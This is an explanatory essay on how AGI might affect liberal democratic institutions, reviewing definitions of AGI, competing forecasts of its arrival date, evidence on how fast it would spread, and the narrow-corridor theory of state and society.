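# Anticipating AGI's effects on liberal democratic institutions when its arrival date and speed of spread are unknown

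## What is being forecast, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Researchers have long argued about whether and when anyone will build it. More recently, some have studied how it would affect liberal democracy, the form of government in which laws, courts, elections and individual rights limit the people who hold power. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) acknowledge that nobody can fully anticipate these effects, but they think a useful forecast is possible. Whether they are right depends first on what they mean by AGI, because people use the term for quite different things.

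### Definitions of AGI

Bullock and his co-authors take their definition of AGI from Google DeepMind researchers. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with humans) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, with "Superhuman" above that. To qualify for a level, a general system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks and be able to learn new skills.

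Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question. For English writing, they would count only people who are literate and fluent in English. In their view, a system qualifies once it has shown that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it.

Bullock and colleagues focus on "Expert AGI," though their introduction describes a stricter standard, AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities on all decision-making tasks. An Expert system would outperform nine in ten tax auditors at most of their desk work but might fail at the rest, so a tax office would still need some auditors. That reason for keeping them would disappear if a system could do everything.

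*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a publication from the American policy research organisation RAND, instead defines AGI by economic value. It describes AGI as systems "capable of performing most economically valuable work" in many different fields at least as well as people do, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. The publication synthesises other people's forecasting work. Language models wrote most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Economic value is attractive as a measure because people already track it, but Sarma and colleagues concede that such definitions leave open which tasks count and how many make "most". Morris and colleagues, who place the OpenAI definition at the Exceptional level, raise two further objections to it. Some abilities that belong to intelligence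 have no clear price, and a definition based on value seems to require that somebody deploy the system, even though law or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use.

RAND's phrase "capable of performing" partly answers the objection about deployment. The objection about price matters more for democracy, because liberal democracy depends on people voting with care and organising neighbourhood petitions, and nobody is paid to do either.

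Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the ladder for treating generality as either "narrow" or "general", and they propose five grades instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. A later Google DeepMind paper that Morris co-wrote, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), changes the comparison group. It says there is still no clear framework for measuring progress. It proposes testing systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On specialist work, beating the median adult from that sample is much easier than beating the median practitioner. Wording alone can also change a forecast greatly. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which two descriptions of machines taking over human work produced median dates 69 years apart.

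### The institutions and the narrow corridor

Liberal democratic institutions are the rules that limit power, together with the bodies that uphold them. Bullock and colleagues list the rule of law with an independent judiciary, separation of powers, individual rights, competitive markets with secure property, and free expression with a free press. They leave out competitive elections, which also belong on the list, though they cite elsewhere voters' power to punish bad governments in elections.

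*The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers one explanation of what keeps such institutions standing. It compares the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and act together through strikes, parties or protests. Where the state far outweighs society, there is a Despotic Leviathan, a state too strong for society to restrain (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's word for the state). An Absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. Liberty lasts only in the narrow corridor between the two, where state and society are close to balance.

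Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, use a formal model to explain why balance between state and society is not enough and both must grow. In the model, society competes with the elite who control the state, and the winner sets policy in its own interest. The elite build state capacity, such as the ability to collect taxes, while society builds its capacity for collective action. Each kind of capacity produces some benefit for everyone and improves its owner's chance of winning, though luck also plays a part. Capacity takes the most resources to build at the start and fewer past a threshold. For example, a tax office has to recruit, train and station its collectors before it can raise much money, but after that it can expand more easily.

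Where a country ends up then depends on where it starts. If the elite has a large head start, it comes to dominate society, as in early modern Prussia. If society has a large head start, it leaves little room for a state to develop, as in Montenegro. If the two start roughly level, each side's gains give the other a reason to build more capacity, and both end up with a great deal of it, as in Switzerland. The balanced state becomes more capable than the despotic one, because an elite without a serious rival has less reason to keep investing. A free society therefore stays in the corridor because both sides keep building capacity. If the state gains while society stands still, the country drifts towards despotism.

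The same shock can therefore have opposite effects in different places. A shock that strengthens the state may bring a country with a weak state into balance, or push a balanced country into despotism. Acemoglu and Robinson's paper discusses shocks in general, with war as a leading case, and Bullock and colleagues apply the reasoning to technology. They argue that industrial employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and that democratic states adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining. They note that observers have credited the internet with a similar effect in the Arab Spring and in the rise of Western populism. AGI could give the state far better surveillance while also giving individuals and private groups the means to overwhelm the state's authority. The historical cases make this plausible, but they are analogies and do not show how large either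 effect would be.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

A serious complaint about the corridor is that there is no agreed way to locate a country in it. The 2019 book describes national histories as paths across the chart, but Songhori (2026) points out in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* that the book plots none of them. Without coordinates, an analyst can decide whether a country was balanced by looking at whether it stayed free, and a framework used that way can explain any outcome afterwards but can't forecast one.

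Acemoglu and Robinson reply that their theory makes predictions that could turn out false. If the same pro-state shock hits two countries with equally well-organised societies, the one with the stronger state should be more likely to turn despotic. The theory also implies that the longer a country has been despotic, the harder it will be to reach a balance between state and society, and they apply this to China. To measure the state's strength, they point to its capacity to tax. Tax revenue is close to 50% of national income in western and northern Europe but less than 10% in many sub-Saharan African countries. This measures only the state's side of the balance, and it would be a poor guide to the effects of AI, since a government could use AI to learn far more about its citizens without collecting more tax.

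Songhori's preprint tries to measure both axes, the power of the state and the power of society. Four large language models scored twelve countries on each axis from 0 to 10, decade by decade, listing each decade's main events before scoring it. Most countries' positions matched the book's account. Songhori had expected Zambia to fall below the corridor, but its scores placed it inside.

The models agreed only moderately on these scores. On a scale where 1 means that their scores changed identically from decade to decade, agreement was 0.68 for the state and either 0.70 or 0.66 for society (the preprint gives both figures); researchers usually want more than 0.8. Songhori also compared the scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert judgements about political regimes. Changes in society's score mostly went in the same direction as V-Dem's, but for most countries changes in the state's score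 were almost unrelated to V-Dem's. This is partly because the V-Dem measure Songhori chose for the state records control over territory, which hardly changes in any settled state. V-Dem's data was also very probably in the models' training data, so even the agreement on society is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

The complaint is therefore still partly right. The corridor is a reasonable guide to which side a new technology strengthens, but we cannot yet use it to tell how close a particular country is to the edge. Anyone who claims that AGI will push a named country over the edge is guessing at that distance.

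### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters who share a definition of AGI may still mean different events by "AGI by 2030". Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is capability, when some system becomes able to do the work, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when organisations build that capability into widely used products and routines. The third is societal change, when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international relations become large enough to measure. "Arrival" means the date when the capability first exists, and "diffusion" means the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use.

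Computer scientists usually forecast capability, and economists usually forecast the change in society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right. Society can change long after a capability arrives. American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though user numbers are weak evidence of productivity gains.

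Bullock and colleagues call it a common trap to confuse capability, deployment and economic impact, and they describe a government tax department that adopted a system for detecting fraud. The system correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. But the department itself had barely changed. It had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings, and it followed up late and inconsistently.

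Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities can also matter before wide deployment. For instance, a security service with sole access to a very capable system could seriously harm its opponents' rights while the general public was not using anything like it.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

People regularly plan around unknown dates, and often they can put odds on them. Risk means that they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel. In Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can name the outcomes but have no sound basis for the odds. For example, someone who opens a shop to sell a new kind of product knows that the shop may thrive or fail, but has no record of similar shops to estimate the chances from.

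Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how things work, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Parents face it when they decide what a five-year-old should learn to prepare for work. They do not know what will shape the job market in twenty years, so they cannot estimate probabilities, and they may disagree about whether to aim for a high income or a settled life.

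AGI has all of these features. Researchers disagree about the model. Some think that more computing power and data will be enough, while others think intelligence needs mechanisms nobody has yet discovered. They also disagree about the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk, and the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's record. People also value the outcomes differently. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently. Better evidence would narrow the disputes about models and probabilities, but it would not settle disagreements about values, such as how much privacy a citizen should give up for safer streets.

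### The problem as Bullock, Hammond and Krier pose it

Bullock and colleagues write that it is "impossible to fully anticipate the impact of AGI on liberal democratic institutions". They see enormous uncertainty about how AI capabilities will develop over the medium term. Even after AGI arrives, its effects would depend on things no one can foresee, such as how fast it spreads and what rules govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They offer what they describe as a non-exhaustive list of institutional variables that AGI seems highly likely to affect whenever it comes. An institutional variable is a cost, capacity or constraint on which an institution depends and which technology can change. One example is the cost of monitoring people, which falls when police can watch a city with cameras and capable software instead of posting an officer on every corner.

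The six variables are coordination mechanisms (the ways people and groups act together), legibility (the anthropologist James C. Scott's term for how far a government can see and record what people do), monitoring and compliance costs, scalability (whether public bodies can handle far more work, far faster), privacy-enhancing technologies, and identity verification.

The list does not settle whether courts or newspapers will become stronger or weaker. It relies on one judgement of probability, "highly likely", even though experts cannot agree on probabilities in this subject. That judgement is defensible only if the link between AGI and, say, cheaper surveillance is more certain than any estimate of when AGI will arrive.

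## How uncertain is the date of arrival?

Published estimates of when machines will match or beat people at their work run from 2027 to the 2090s. Forecasters reach these dates mainly by surveying researchers, pooling many people's predictions, modeling how much computing power AGI would need, or extending trends in what AI systems can already do. People who quote these dates often leave out the definitions and conditions attached to them.

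### Surveys of researchers

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone adopts them. This is a higher standard than the one for the Expert AGI that Bullock and his co-authors discuss.

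AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those who did. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

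AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the median for this was 2116, against 2047 for every task, the 69-year gap mentioned earlier. In the latest round it was 2098, still 56 years after the date for tasks. The gap is hard to explain, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires deployment, but the definition covers only what people could build. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers are unsure why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and questions may contribute. Many respondents probably reacted to the wording and had no worked-out picture of the future.

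Smaller choices in how a survey is worded and analysed also affect the forecast. Some respondents name the year in which the chance will reach a given level, while others give the chance for a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that this kind of framing can move the median by ten to fifteen years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that each respondent supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to use judgement to fit a curve to each person's answers and then to merge the curves.

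The survey dates have not always moved earlier, either. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), respondents gave even odds of arrival by a date between 2040 and 2050, about the same as AI Impacts' respondents give now. The older survey also set a lower bar, asking about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues mention an analysis of limited data on past predictions, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction. The latest survey answer, 18 years away, falls within that range.

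### Panels and forecasting platforms

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century". This forecast is about social change, and AGI could arrive well before or well after that change.

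The institute also described a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say it came closest to what had happened. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute's report first gave this as a 23% probability, and the institute reworded it after criticism. The difference is large, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will.

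Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from many people, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus forecasters have a good record on questions that have already resolved. But the site needs concrete criteria for judging whether AGI has arrived, and those it uses set a lower bar than many definitions do. This probably makes its dates earlier than those in surveys. Skill at short-range questions also may not carry over to long-range ones like this. In one tournament, skilled forecasters and AI experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

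### Models based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model is the most influential attempt to derive a date from computing power. It estimates how much computation the human brain performs, then uses trends in hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency to project when AI developers will have comparable resources. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues say that newer data on the same trends gives a date around 2030.

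The advantage of this method is that critics can see and change every assumption. Its weakest assumption is the anchor, because nobody knows whether matching the brain's computation is necessary or sufficient for AGI. Tom Davidson's later model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Under many of his assumptions, AI goes from helping researchers slightly to being able to replace them in only a few years.

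### Extending METR's task horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised estimates of January 2026, notes that growth is much faster in the new figures, in which the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days.

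Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and we want to know when one will handle a working month, about 167 hours. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the increase will take about 10 months. If each takes 207 days, close to METR's original estimate, it will take about 23 months. This example is only illustrative, because the whole calculation lies above 16 hours, where METR calls measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

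A model's horizon also depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The two figures are again about 3.4 doublings apart. If both horizons grow at the same rate, a tax office that needs 80% success might therefore wait 10 to 23 months beyond the dates above.

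It is also unclear what horizon would count as AGI, or even as the automation of programming. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's horizons to predict when AI would reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain that Kokotajlo cut the 80%-success horizon he thought this would require from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons grow steadily, doubling every four months as he estimates, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

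By August the group preferred instead to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon's doublings will speed up, which can lead to vastly different dates.

### The revisions of November 2026

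The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time, 2027 was the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, but his median was already 2028 and some other members' medians were later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group then moved its dates earlier again during 2026, most sharply in November.

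The main cause was a report on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding, published on 5 November. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that the use of AI in research caused about 80% of the acceleration. This would mean that AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one, since 80% of the extra 90% is 72%.

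Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company with such a system would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They define such a system as one that outperforms top experts at virtually every task, which is well beyond the threshold for AGI.

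Lifland and colleagues had been badly surprised. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. A surprise that large is a good reason to change the forecast, but also to doubt the model behind it, and the group has not settled on an explanation for the error.

They estimated the new date in several ways. A straight-line projection of recent progress gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report in their work gave mid-2028. They also used their own model, which gave February 2027 once they kept only the runs that matched METR's finding. The dates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates draw heavily on evidence from a single company.

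Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate of progress plausible. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to twelve times as productive, but METR treated the poll as very weak evidence.

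Other forecasters have shifted their estimates less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published before METR's report, cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A system could reach that milestone and still do badly at other kinds of work, such as running a public hearing.

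### Disagreement about how progress works

Researchers remain divided over whether current methods can lead to AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. About 22% thought AGI already existed, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Yet 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were confident that current methods were enough. The sample is small, but the division matters because, if AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, we cannot extend METR's trend line to predict when someone will have it.

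Forecasters also disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development. As AI does more of the research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the computing power available for their experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that nobody knows how this would affect progress, which could stall for lack of computing power or accelerate enormously. The post defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 25% and 75% dates are 18 years apart, even though they come from one forecaster using one definition.

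### Why the forecasts are hard to check

Nobody yet has a track record on AGI, and benchmarks are a poor substitute for one. Sarma and colleagues note that within two years of a leading benchmark's release, the best models often score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the scores.

Some shorter forecasts have already resolved. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Even someone who predicted every benchmark score correctly could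 be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive, if the benchmarks miss abilities that AGI would need.

Many of the people who supply the evidence also have an interest in it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares on the stock market. The company then removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap, because the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, as Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The case for a lasting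 acceleration therefore depends partly on models the public has not seen.

The AI Futures Project has a different kind of interest, because it campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development and an early date strengthens its case. That is no reason to think its forecasts are dishonest, and the group published later dates in December 2025 when its model supported them.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Predicting an early date may attract investment that brings AGI forward, or cause enough alarm that companies and governments slow down. Lifland and colleagues hope for the second effect. Their forecast assumes that nobody slows development substantially, so if governments imposed a pause and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, that would not show that the forecast was wrong, and we would never learn whether it was right.

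### Are the dates hype?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that uncertainty about AGI helps its promoters. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product soon arrives and people can see whether it works. What he calls "deep hype" places the promise in a vague and distant future, where nobody can check it, so attention and investment continue. This benefits venture capitalists, who fund young companies long before they make a profit. A vague technology appeals to many kinds of investor, and its promoters can redefine it after a disappointment, which would be much harder with something as specific as insulin. He also argues that promises about AGI make regulation look obsolete and present private companies as the ones who should decide humanity's future, which takes decisions away from democratic institutions.

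The main reply, from Sarma and colleagues, is that surveys, forecasting platforms and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates in recent years. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence, although every method has serious limitations. The reply has some force, because most of the academics AI Impacts surveys do not raise venture capital, and growth in computing power can be measured. But the methods are less independent than they look. Survey respondents and Metaculus users see the same new models and read much of the same news, and the AI Futures Project builds on METR's data. Agreement between the methods is better evidence of the direction of change than of any particular date.

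The charge of deep hype applies well to a company leader who promises AGI "soon" without defining it. It is much less convincing against Lifland and colleagues, who defined their milestone and named a year that is almost here. Commercial motives are a good reason to discount a company's own dates, but they do not show that AGI is far away, because a claim that helps raise money can still be true.

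### What the date changes for institutions

The arrival date mainly determines how long democratic institutions have to prepare. From late 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast leaves about a year, the Metaculus median about seven years and the AI Impacts survey about sixteen. In sixteen years a legislature could pass a law on police use of AI, see a court strike part of it down, and write a better one after the next election, while most legislatures would struggle to pass even the first version in one year. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

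An early arrival would also affect some institutions more than others. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, building capacity takes the most resources at the start. A police force that already has cameras and databases could begin using more capable software fairly soon. A court or citizens' group with no technical staff would first have to find money, hire people and learn what to ask for, and it would have less time to do so if AGI arrived early.

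## How fast would AGI spread, and who would have it first?

Most of AGI's effects on courts, ministries, newspapers and protest movements will come only as people put it to use, which could take months or decades after it arrives. Some groups will start using it before others. Power shifts towards the state if the police adopt AGI years before the judges and journalists who keep watch on them, and away from the state if companies and private groups adopt it years before public agencies do.

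### Why use lags behind invention

Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. At first only a few enthusiasts use it, and growth is slow because hardly anyone else has seen it work. Adoption speeds up as users persuade their neighbours and competitors, then slows again once only the most reluctant remain. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

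Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t, m is the year in which adoption reaches half, and k sets how steeply adoption rises. Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes about 4.4 years if k is 1 and almost 15 years if k is 0.3.

Buying a technology is only part of adopting it. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on why companies struggle to get value from AI, draws on the sociologist Everett Rogers's five stages of adoption, in which an organisation learns about a technology, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to work, and then confirms or reverses its decision. Most failures happen in the last two stages. For example, the fraud-detection system at the government tax department described earlier worked, but the staff had no procedure for acting on the results.

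Reorganisation often takes longest. When electricity became available, many owners of steam-powered American factories first added an electric motor to the existing shafts and belts, which raised their costs and left the layout much as it was. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a blog summary of research on the period, factories took about forty years to reach half their eventual level of electrification. This helps to explain why the productivity gains mentioned earlier came so late. An office that adds AI to its existing forms and approvals is in a similar position. The larger gains come from redesigning the work, which means changing people's jobs.

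Bullock and colleagues also point to a shortage of people who can make the technology work in organisations. They add that many employers restrict the use of AI and that the public is slow to trust it in areas such as health care. Old computer systems cause further delay. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are now obvious.

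Two more obstacles, procurement and liability, are especially severe for public bodies. A ministry usually has to write a specification, invite bids, check the winner's security and defend its choice if losing bidders challenge it, and by then the model it chose may be out of date. Before a benefits agency lets software stop someone's payments, it also needs to know who will be liable if the software is wrong.

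The best-known study of how long technologies take to spread is Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely between countries and was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn measured the lag only until a country began to use the technology, so widespread use took longer. Because the average includes older technologies such as steamships, it is a poor guide to how fast software spreads, but the differences between countries suggest that AGI could reach some democracies long after others.

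### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of their argument, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades. He divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies then build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Next, individuals begin to use those products. Finally, organisations, laws and social norms adapt.

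A delay can arise at any of these stages. A model that passes the bar exam may still be useless to a law firm, because legal work differs from exam questions and lawyers can't file a brief that cites invented cases. People need time to learn new tools, and firms need even longer to reorganise. Narayanan also thinks slow adoption holds back invention. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from text on the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated counts against this argument, at least for software, where a company can set its models tasks and check the results without waiting for customers.

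In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. They do not expect capabilities to stall, but they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better system cannot remove them. Earlier technologies have already sped up the parts of a job that are easy to speed up, and regulation often slows the rest. In some fields, competition uses up the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can produce five times as many documents, the court may take longer to reach a judgment.

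Radiology is their most striking example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within five years. Yet official projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that this does not seem to be because radiologists are better than the machines at any specific ability. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

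*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that even a slow transformation can be unlike any earlier one. This objection is fair, and it matters for democracy. A police force might take twenty years to replace most of its officers with software and still end up unlike any that a free society has lived with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

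### Could AGI help to install itself?

One reason to expect AI to spread faster is that its users need little new equipment. Anthropic (2025) points out that it runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. By its account, the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. Electricity took more than thirty years to reach farm households after it reached the cities. Anthropic sells AI, so it has reason to emphasise such comparisons, but its point about infrastructure is hard to dispute.

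A stronger argument applies only to systems much more capable than today's. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that such systems could adapt themselves to an organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, while competition pushed everyone to adopt them. For example, consultants today might spend a year working out how to connect new software to a tax office's forty-year-old database. An AGI system could perhaps read the old code, write the connection, draft the new procedures and train the staff within weeks.

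AGI could not vote a government office a budget, sign the contract or take legal responsibility for a wrongful penalty. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays an argument from Citadel Securities, a trading firm, that people are confusing AI's improvement with its adoption, and that AI may speed up the first without speeding up the second.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on what delays adoption. AGI could do a lot to make up for missing skills and replace old software, but much less to change laws, budgets and public consent. Private firms are held up mostly by skills and software, while public agencies face plenty of both kinds of delay. If AGI does speed up its own adoption, it will probably help companies more than agencies, and the gap between them could widen even as everyone adopts faster. Security services may be an exception,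 since governments often let them buy equipment in secret and under looser rules.

Current data cannot settle how fast AGI would spread. As Sarma and colleagues point out, people who expect rapid diffusion can always argue that today's AI cannot yet overcome the obstacles, and we may have to wait for far more capable systems to find out.

### What the adoption figures measure

The most familiar evidence of rapid adoption is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months. Narayanan and Kapoor call the popular chart of this growth misleading because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until your friends join, and because two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. They add that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. That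 figure counts someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day.

Many people with access to a new AI tool may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically. The episode is evidence that AGI could spread slowly, since hundreds of millions of people ignored a better tool that was one click away, but also that it could spread quickly, since a single product change removed much of the barrier.

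Many people use AI at work, but for only a small part of what they do. Anthropic reports that 40% of American employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Narayanan gives a similar figure for American adults who use generative AI, but puts its share of working hours at only 0.5–3.5%. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about a quarter more done in the hours when they use it. Most doctors say they use AI, but this includes software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

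The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they had recently used AI in any business function rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large companies are further ahead. The consultancy McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion, up from 27% a year earlier, are scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on their operating profit, no more than the year before.

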